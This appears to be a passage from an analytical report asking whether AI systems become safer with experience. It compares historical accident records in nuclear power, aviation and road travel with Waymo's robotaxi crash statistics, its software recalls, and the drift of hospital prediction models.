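Severity did not follow frequency down. Wheatley and colleagues found that after Three Mile Island, moderately costly accidents became less common, but the remaining accidents included a larger share of extreme ones. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. They describe the costs since 1979 with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an accident costs more than x is

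$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge u$$

where u is the smallest cost in the range and α sets how quickly large accidents become rare. They estimated α at about 0.55. About 28% of accidents then cost at least ten times the minimum, and about 2% cost at least a thousand times the minimum.

When α is below 1, the average cost per accident never settles at a fixed value, because sooner or later one accident costs more than all the earlier ones combined. The total cost of n accidents typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). At α = 0.55, ten times as many accidents cost about 66 times as much in total, so the average cost per accident is about 6.6 times higher. The cost of a real accident must have some upper limit, but 174 accidents are too few to find it.

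Even this distribution may understate the largest disasters. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the biggest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to fit the same pattern as the rest. It proposes that accidents run out of control once a radiation release passes some threshold. The evidence for a separate mechanism is weak because there are only a handful of such events.

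For a technology like this, the accident rate can fall sharply while expected harm barely changes. This happens if safety measures prevent most moderate accidents but leave the worst ones as likely as before. The same may be true of AI agents if, as Pan and colleagues suggest, most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

### The technologies missing from the record

The longest records of harm are for technologies that people kept using, and people tend to abandon technologies that stay dangerous. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships, for example, disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, so there is no century-long record of their harm rate. Old technologies still in use are therefore a biased sample for predicting how a new technology's harm rate will change.

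The same thing happens within an industry. Boeing groups together airliner types that have not flown commercially in the last five years, such as the Comet, the 707 and the early 747s. These types made about 7% of all jet departures since 1959 but suffered 392 of the 1,047 hull losses, or 37%. Excluding them lowers the historical rate from 1.05 hull losses per million departures to about 0.71. Airlines retired most of these types because they were old or burned too much fuel, not because they were dangerous, but an analyst who looked only at the types still in service would understate the historical loss rate regardless of the reason.

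A record can also mislead by starting too late. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke apart in the air in early 1954 because of metal fatigue, and that version never returned to airline service. Airbus' series starts in 1958, the year a redesigned Comet began to fly, and Boeing's starts in 1959, so both leave out the 1954 crashes.

Concorde's fatal crash rate, by contrast, stayed at zero for 24 years of passenger service, until one caught fire and crashed near Paris in July 2000. Because Concordes had made so few flights, that one accident gave the type 11.63 hull losses per million departures. This was the highest rate of any type that Boeing listed individually in 2003, the year airlines retired Concorde.

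Withdrawing dangerous products reduces the average harm rate, much as the failure rate of a batch of electronic parts falls once the flawed ones have failed. But one such drop is no reason to expect another, and it happens only if someone notices which product is dangerous and has the power or incentive to withdraw it.

### What brought the rates down

According to the first-day claim, improvement comes from use. Every older technology whose harm rate fell over a long period also had people outside the manufacturer who investigated accidents and could compel changes. Barnett credits collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes. Airbus, which might be expected to stress its own technology, also credits regulation, training and a change in attitudes. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example,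 airlines began to train crews to communicate better and to challenge a captain's mistakes.

Differences between countries suggest how much these institutions matter. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. From 2018 to 2022, a passenger in the worst group was 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as one in the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so better aircraft can't explain most of that gap, although poorer countries do fly older ones. Grouping countries by safety record exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the gap is still ten times as wide as the one between Airbus's third and fourth generations of jet.

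It is less clear how much of the fall in road deaths was due to regulation. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the US public health agency, dates systematic safety efforts to the 1960s. Two 1966 laws let the federal government set standards for vehicles and roads. Manufacturers added seat belts, shatter-resistant windshields and steering wheels that absorb energy, and highway departments added guardrails and poles that break away on impact. The death rate was falling again by 1970.

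But deaths per mile had also fallen for decades before 1966. They declined by about 3.9% a year from 1921 to 1961 and by about 3.3% a year from 1966 to 2014. On these figures alone, the federal standards did not speed up the decline. Defenders of the standards can reply that the easiest improvements came first, and that the rise of the early 1960s might have continued without new measures. The earlier period also had regulation, since states were introducing driver's licenses, traffic signals and speed limits.

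Users also changed their behavior, often because a law required it. Seat belts were standard equipment in American cars long before most people wore them, so most of their benefit came years later, after laws and habits changed. Only about 11% of people wore them in 1981. States began to require belt use in 1984, and by 1997 use had risen to 68%. CDC reports that death rates fell by 13% to 46% after states let the police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt.

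This history is consistent with the argument that use exposes faults. Crash investigators learn from failures in use, and regulators often write rules in response. But more driving and flying did not lower harm rates on their own, so growing use of AI is a poor basis for predicting a similar decline unless investigators can examine its failures and someone can require the changes they recommend.

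### How fast the designs changed

Investigators also had more time to study each version of an older technology. The intervals between versions of the Boeing 737 were 16, 14 and 19 years. A developer that releases a new main model every six months makes as many replacements in 18 months as Boeing made in those 49 years. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell notes in BuzzFeed News' *The Odds Of The Next Rocket Failure Are Not Small* that even in aviation, accidents increased when the industry moved from propellers to jets and when computers took over the controls.

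Faults appear through use, though, so the number of uses is a better measure than calendar time. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day handles a billion in ten days, about the number of jet departures in Boeing's records since 1959. A fault that causes an obvious failure once in ten million uses would appear about ten times a day. For faults of this kind, an AI model can accumulate more operating experience in a month than an airliner does in its whole service life, and developers can release a correction much faster than an airline can modify its aircraft.

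Finding out why a failure happened takes longer. Investigators had the wreckage and flight recorders from the June 2025 crash of the 787, but they still had not classified the accident when Boeing published its statistics in April 2026. An AI developer that releases a new model every six months would have replaced the one that failed before such an inquiry ended. The findings would still be useful if the next model had the same fault. A new version of an airliner often would, because its designers keep most of the structure, and they can check which parts have changed. The developer of a retrained network would first have to test whether the fault was still there.

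The historical record is therefore most encouraging about AI failures that are frequent, easy to recognize and quick to explain, and much less encouraging about harms that take years to appear or whose causes take years to establish. The bile duct injuries of the early 1990s were discovered because patients returned to the hospital and surgeons had to operate again. Bad advice from a chatbot seldom leaves such evidence, and the model that gave it may no longer exist by the time the harm appears.

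## Do robotaxi crash rates fall with experience?

Robotaxis offer the best available test of whether an AI system becomes safer with use. Since 2021, companies that run driverless cars in the United States have had to report their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Nobody has a comparable count of the harm done by chatbots. But the federal rule doesn't require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, found that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the test covers only Waymo.

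Most studies of these data compare the safety of Waymo's cars with that of human drivers. To learn whether the cars are getting safer, we need to compare Waymo's recent driving with its earlier driving. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported "solid looking safety improvement trends" in charts that compared Waymo with human drivers in each city, but those charts combined all of Waymo's driving to date, so they could not show a trend over time.

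### Disengagements from 2017 to 2019

Before robotaxis carried many passengers, researchers often measured progress by disengagements. Pan and colleagues fitted their monthly trend to the 479 in the California records. For company m in month t, their model is

$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\left(x_{mt}\,e^{a_m + s_m t}\right)$$

where N is the number of disengagements, x is the miles driven, a sets the starting level and s is the monthly slope. Each month, disengagements per mile change by a factor of e^s, which is below 1 if the cars are improving.

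| Company | Monthly slope | Monthly factor | 95% interval for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 0.979 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 0.930 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 0.864 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.008 | 0.96 to 1.05 |

Waymo's result doesn't show whether its crash rate fell. The interval for the change over two years runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of more than 25%.

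Test drivers often take over as a precaution and no harm occurs, so the disengagement rate depends on how cautious the drivers are as well as on the software. Pan and colleagues also point out that this rate misses dangerous behavior when nobody takes over.

Cruise's disengagement rate fell by 7% a month, or about 80% in two years. But in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company stopped its driverless service that month. The years of falling disengagements were little help in predicting what the car would do after hitting a person. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. The study could not calculate a crash rate because it lacked Cruise's mileage.

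### Waymo's published record

Since 2023, Waymo has compared its injury crashes with those of human drivers. An injury crash here is any crash that hurt someone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault.

| Rider-only miles | Data through | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | late 2023 | 0.41 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 22 million | June 2024 | – | – | 73% |
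| 127.2 million | September 2025 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row comes from TechYes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). The second covers only Phoenix and San Francisco and comes from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which came between these two rows and the later ones, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and again found significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

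Waymo's injury crash rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67, but this doesn't show that its cars became more dangerous. The first figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. The fleet has also moved into more difficult places. In 2020 it drove only 74,000 driverless miles, all in Phoenix, and most of its miles are now in other cities.

The definitions changed as well. In October 2024, Waymo began to count crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. This and other corrections added six crashes to the earlier record, according to Waymo's (2025) release notes. In the same release, the company began to weight the human benchmark toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, which raised the benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with 0.8 injury crashes per million miles would have been 73% safer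 than human drivers under the old benchmark and 79% safer under the new one. The change of method could therefore account for most of the apparent improvement from 73% in 2024 to 81% in 2025.

In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. Waymo then dropped its comparison of all crashes, including those with only property damage, but it does not expect the reporting change to affect its injury figures.

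### Injury crashes in the first half of 2026

The last four rows of the table use the same definition of an injury crash, but each covers all of Waymo's driving to date, so a recent change has little effect on the average. If the risk of an injury crash per mile had halved on January 1, 2026, the average for Waymo's four older cities would have fallen only from 0.71 to 0.59 by the end of June.

We isolate the new miles by subtracting Waymo's published figures through December 2025 from those through June 2026. Waymo's web page gives rounded rates instead of crash counts, but in each city only one whole number of crashes fits both the rate and the mileage, so rounding doesn't affect the counts. We exclude Atlanta because it was not in the December comparison. The numbers in parentheses are crashes.

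| City | Waymo rate through December 2025 | Waymo rate, January–June 2026 | Human benchmark, earlier miles | Human benchmark, new miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 (40) | 0.51 (12) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.77 (41) | 0.48 (14) | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (34) | 0.82 (24) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Austin | 0.65 (7) | 0.39 (4) | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All four | 0.71 (122) | 0.59 (54) | 3.9 | 3.3 |

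The four cities had 122 injury crashes in their first 170.7 million miles and 54 in the next 92.0 million. The rate for the new miles was 18% lower. If crashes are independent of one another, the ratio of the two rates and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{54/92.0}{122/170.7} = 0.82, \qquad 0.82 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/54 + 1/122}} = 0.60 \text{ to } 1.13$$

The true change could therefore be anything from a 40% fall to a 13% rise. If the new crash rate held, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 900 million miles at that rate before the difference from the first 170.7 million miles became statistically clear. That would take more than four years at the current pace of driving, although a growing fleet would cover that distance sooner. Waymo could still revise some of the counts.

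Encouragingly, the rate fell in all four cities, which would happen by luck about one time in 16. But the new miles seem to have been on safer streets, where human drivers would have had about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.9 for the earlier miles. Waymo's rate was 18% of the human benchmark in both periods, so by this measure its safety advantage over human drivers stayed the same.

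Most of the fall in the benchmark comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo (2026) reported that it had unified its service area there and begun to serve airports, so its cars were probably driving a larger share of their miles outside the dense center of San Francisco. Changes in how Waymo calculates the benchmark could also have contributed.

Meanwhile, the share of miles driven in Los Angeles, where Waymo's rate is highest, grew from 22% to 32%. Allowing for both changes, the new miles would have produced about 61 crashes if Waymo's rate in each city had stayed at the same percentage of the human benchmark. Waymo had 54, which suggests an improvement of about 11%, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

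Including Waymo's intermediate releases, which run through September 2025 and March 2026, gives much the same result. The rate in the four cities was 0.74 through September 2025, 0.64 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.65 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.53 in the second. As a share of the human benchmark, it was 19%, 17%, 18% and 18% over the same periods.

Fitting Crow's power law to the September 2025 and June 2026 totals gives a growth exponent β of about 0.86, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 1.07. At 0.86, ten times the exposure would lower the crash rate by 28%. The American road death rate fell faster, with a β of about 0.5, but two totals less than a year apart are a weak basis for comparison with a century of driving.

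### Other measures of the same driving

The rate of crashes in which an airbag went off rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles. The four cities had 48 of these crashes through December 2025 and 30 in the next six months. The 16% increase could also be chance, since the interval for the change runs from a 27% fall to an 83% rise. Citing the fall in injury crashes as proof of progress would require explaining why airbag crashes did not fall too.

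The figures for the worst crashes are more favorable. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death in the first 127 million miles and none in the next 144 million. If the underlying rate had stayed constant, there would be about a 10% chance of all three falling in the earlier period. Recent serious crashes may also be missing, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. Deaths alone are too rare for Waymo to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

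Other sources don't show a clear trend either. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles filings to a California regulator, shows 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025, up 0.9. This rate covers collisions in general and is per trip instead of per mile, so longer trips alone could raise it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no significant trend in media-reported incidents per mile.

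Waymo's injury crash rate may be hard to lower further partly because other drivers cause many of the crashes. Of the 183 injury crashes through June 2026, including Atlanta's, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. In such crashes, the other driver usually hits the Waymo car. Among two-vehicle crashes of this type, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which a person had struck the Waymo car and two in which the Waymo car had struck the other vehicle. Waymo's engineers can make a car brake more gently or choose a better place to stop, but they can't control the driver behind it. By contrast, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404.

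### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues, who did not rely on Waymo's benchmark, started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and ineligible cases, then read the remaining 736 descriptions to judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police. They found that 22% would or might have been reported, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding highways for both Waymo and human drivers.

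| City | Waymo, 2023 | Waymo, 2024 | Waymo, 2021–2024 | Human drivers, same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.53 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 2.44 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | – | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.75 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Austin is the only city where Waymo had the higher rate, but it had just two crashes there.

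The study also reports each year separately. Waymo's overall crash rate fell by a third from 2023 to 2024, but with only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, the interval runs from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. The injury crash rate fell more. There were six injury crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024, although Waymo's cars drove more than four times as far in 2024. If the injury crash rate per mile had been constant, there would have been only about a 3% chance of at least six of those 14 crashes happening in 2023.

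This is the best evidence in Waymo's record that its cars became safer with experience, but it isn't strong. In seven other crashes from the study period, nobody recorded how serious the injuries were, and a few of them could change the result. Crash rates also vary for reasons unrelated to software. Between 2023 and 2024, the crash rate for human drivers rose 22% in Phoenix and fell 25% in San Francisco.

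Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. Earlier studies had put the reduction at 64% for Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, and 55% for Waymo itself. The researchers took this to indicate that the company is "maintaining a level of safety" as it expands, not that it is improving. Waymo similarly said in June 2026 that the "consistency of safety performance" stood out.

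A company's overall crash rate can stay flat even as its cars become safer on each street, if it expands onto harder streets as fast as its software improves. That could describe Waymo's early expansion from Phoenix into San Francisco. It is a poor explanation for the first half of 2026, when the new miles seem to have been easier on average, judging by the human benchmark. The cleanest test is a city where Waymo has operated for years, such as Phoenix. Its injury crash rate there fell by 12% in the first half of 2026, but with only 12 new crashes, the uncertainty interval runs from a 54% fall to a 67% rise.

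### Tesla's figures

Tesla has published a longer series of crash rates for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises. In its first quarterly safety report, in 2018, Tesla reported one crash per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot in use. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one per 6.36 million miles, so the crash rate nearly halved in seven years. But the rate rose 11% in the last of those years, from one crash per 7.08 million miles.

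These figures do not show how much the software improved. Over the same seven years, Tesla's figure for driving without Autopilot got worse, from one crash per 1.92 million miles to one per 993,000. Tesla drivers probably did not become twice as dangerous. Changes in Tesla's methods, or in which trips people used Autopilot for, probably explain much of the difference, and could have affected the Autopilot figure too. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and the supervising driver prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.

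Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car who could stop it. By October, the cars had driven about 250,000 miles there. At Waymo's injury crash rate, we would expect only about a sixth of an injury crash over that distance, so those early months could not have shown a trend. Unlike Waymo, Tesla does not publish regular mileage figures, so outsiders cannot build a comparable series from its crash reports.

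### Objections to the comparison with people

Some critics consider the average human driver too low a standard for robotaxis. Streetsblog USA made this objection in the headline of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a robotaxi safe, but they defend the benchmark as a measure of how people actually drive. In a stricter comparison that Waymo cites from its study with Swiss Re, its robotaxis had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models driven by people.

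The human benchmark depends on uncertain adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate through June 2026 would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, while the IIHS study found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap may come from California's police records, which according to Waymo omit many crashes that only damage property. If so, the IIHS study makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are.

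Empty cars are another problem, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of driverless cars from several companies with human ones. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with passengers aboard. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the human and driverless rates. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

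Quartz (2026) reported two further criticisms, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped and that much of the data comes from Waymo itself. But the company's human benchmark excludes freeways and covers the same areas, and anyone can download the crash data. The IIHS study provides some independent support, although it too had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Some differences in driving conditions make Waymo look worse. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says the overnight share of its miles is about four times the average person's, and crash rates are higher late at night.

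Most of these objections matter less when we compare Waymo with its own past, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out. Errors that change over time can still distort the comparison. For example, if Waymo's cars drove empty less often, more people would be exposed to injury, and the injury crash rate could rise without any change in the software. More daytime driving would probably lower the rate.

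A lower crash rate also doesn't guarantee less total harm, because robotaxis may add traffic. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra miles could reduce or reverse the benefit. At the rates through June 2026, for each mile of human driving it replaced, Waymo could add about 4.6 miles on top of the replacement mile before total injury crashes rose, provided that the extra traffic did not make other drivers crash more often.

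Crash rates also miss harm that involves no crash. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* noted that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. The data also omit most cases where a robotaxi drives onto a flooded road or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so the crash rate could stay flat while such failures became more or less common.

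## What happens when an AI system meets new conditions?

In the past year, Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes, mostly without hitting anything. Some of these failures happened in situations the cars had rarely or never encountered before. Reliability growth models assume that a system's conditions of use stay the same. Distribution shift, a change from the conditions in which developers trained or tested the system, violates this assumption.

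Conditions sometimes change because of outside events, such as a storm that floods a road or a new disease that fills a hospital. Sometimes the operator changes them by deploying the system in a new city or on a new kind of road. People may also change their behavior because of the system. For example, doctors who rely on an automatic warning may stop ordering the tests that the software uses to generate it. An operator can prepare for an expansion, but often learns of the other changes only after they have begun.

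If repairs work, the failure rate falls while conditions are stable, jumps when the operator expands into new conditions, and then falls again from the higher level. As with a changing mix of tasks, the size of the jump depends on the share of use in the new conditions. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 failures per million miles on familiar streets and 3 on unfamiliar ones. Moving 10% of its miles to the unfamiliar streets raises the overall rate by 50%, to 0.75, while moving 1% raises it by only 5%.

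### Stopped school buses

Waymo's school bus failures began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case came on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected all 3,067 vehicles between November 5 and 17.

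This was a regression, but it worked like a distribution shift within the car's software. The feature for making way had been harmless until another part of the software began sending it different predictions.

The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and November 20, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road. Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, that five came after the company had assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing them on every car until November 17.

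Later cases are harder to dismiss. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions another violation in Austin on December 1. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but this time the immediate cause was a person's mistake.

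In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the repair. The failure recurred, but the repair may still have helped. Waymo finished it eight weeks after the first known case, whereas the following year had about 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout that year, most would have come after the repair even if the weekly rate had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

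NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that an inquiry is not a finding and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years.

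Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes, rather than a software repair, to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. In May it was still developing a permanent remedy.

The failure recurred a month later, when another empty car drove onto a flooded Atlanta road during storms on May 20 and got stuck. Waymo suspended service there, as it had in San Antonio since late April, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo said the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then halted service in five cities. Suspending service lowers total harm by taking the cars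 off the road, but it is not reliability growth.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began to offer freeway rides in late 2025. The freeways were a deliberate expansion, and the cars soon had trouble with construction zones:

| Dates in 2026 | Failures | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
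| May 18 | Seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the Bay Area, driving between cones | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from June 16 to 29, and began to resume service on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entries into closed lanes | – |
| November 9 | Three more entries | Halted freeway driving nationwide after California barred it |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) describes the autumn ones. The June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better and stop the cars from treating other hazards as more important, but it did not end the problem. By late November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and had no permanent remedy.

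The cars entered closed lanes 13 times in 38 days in the spring and 11 times in 40 days in the autumn. Without the freeway mileage for each period, we can't tell whether the rate per mile fell. Fifteen of the 24 events happened on just three days. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same construction site, so these events provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would.

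Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The events would therefore leave Waymo's crash rate unchanged, even though California's regulator called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in the closed lanes.

### What one city's record is worth in another

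Before a robotaxi company has driven in a new city, anyone estimating its crash rate there has to borrow evidence from other places. Insurers have an old method for combining a small local record with a larger one, called credibility weighting:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{local rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{average rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w+K}$$

Here w is the number of miles driven locally. K is large if local records are noisy and small if the cities' true rates differ widely. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault:

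| City | Million miles | Local rate | Weight on local rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even in Phoenix, the four-city average gets slightly more weight than the local record. These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would need about 500 million miles to get 90% of the weight.

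Cities can differ even when an estimate puts heavy weight on their average. Jang also predicted each city's crashes from the other three. A model that gave every city the same rate scored −133, while one that let cities differ scored −28, where scores closer to zero are better. Giving more weight to cities with similar streets, traffic and populations made no clear difference to the predictions, but simulations suggested that it would take about 12 cities to detect a benefit reliably. So the crash data do not yet show which cities' records best predict crashes in a new city.

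Jang's estimates for new cities are too low to use as they stand. The medians for Miami, Boston and Denver are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.0 crashes per million miles, all far below Phoenix's 2.9. The likely reason is that the formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, that effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in 99% of the crashes. Including it would raise the estimates to roughly 4 to 7 crashes per million miles.

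The local rates are also inexact, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of all Waymo driving through 2025. Los Angeles's and Austin's shares have grown since then, so their true rates are probably lower than those in the table.

The ranges are more informative than the medians. For Miami, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the crash rate there was still very uncertain after more than 100 million miles of driving in four other cities.

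### From one hospital to another

Hospitals have a similar problem when they buy software developed on data from other hospitals' patients. The best-known case involves a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model had given the first patient the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

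A second Michigan study, in 2024, found that the original model's predictions were barely better than chance when researchers counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been relying on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. If doctors had started waiting for its alert before ordering tests, it would have lost some of that information.

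Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues looked at AI medical devices more broadly in a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum. Of the 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized through November 2024, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, and these accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The recalls mainly affected devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test of how well the device performs on patients or their records. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

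This pattern seems to support the first-day claim, since so many problems surfaced early. But the number of authorizations has grown quickly, so many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Recalls also depend on how widely hospitals use a device and how closely its maker monitors it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Missing validation is a plausible cause of early recalls, because without it the first hospitals to use a device have to discover how it performs on their patients. The study did not establish that missing validation caused the early recalls, or that changed conditions caused the errors.

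Studies of drift, a gradual change in a model's performance after training, give more direct evidence. A 2017 study by Sharon Davis and colleagues tracked how well models predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk, which a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed.

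More recently, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues (2025) used the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted deaths. They found harmful shifts associated with patients' ages, the type of hospital, where patients had come from and changes in laboratory tests. Retraining the model whenever monitoring detected a shift improved its performance during the Covid-19 pandemic. This is encouraging, although the researchers tested retraining on past records, not in a working hospital.

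### Can operators keep each jump small?

Operators can reply that they control how fast they expand and can enter new conditions in stages, as developers do when they release a new version. The new conditions then make up only a small share of use until repairs have lowered the failure rate there. Waymo withdrew when it found problems, and it reported no collisions from the school bus fault. The harm from these jumps appears to have been small so far.

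The freeway case is the best test of this reply, because Waymo chose when to enter freeways and could leave them immediately. It twice restricted freeway driving and then resumed it, and the failures recurred both times. The autumn events in the recall began more than three months after service resumed in June. If no such events happened earlier, an operator who waited three months to judge the repair would have concluded that it had worked.

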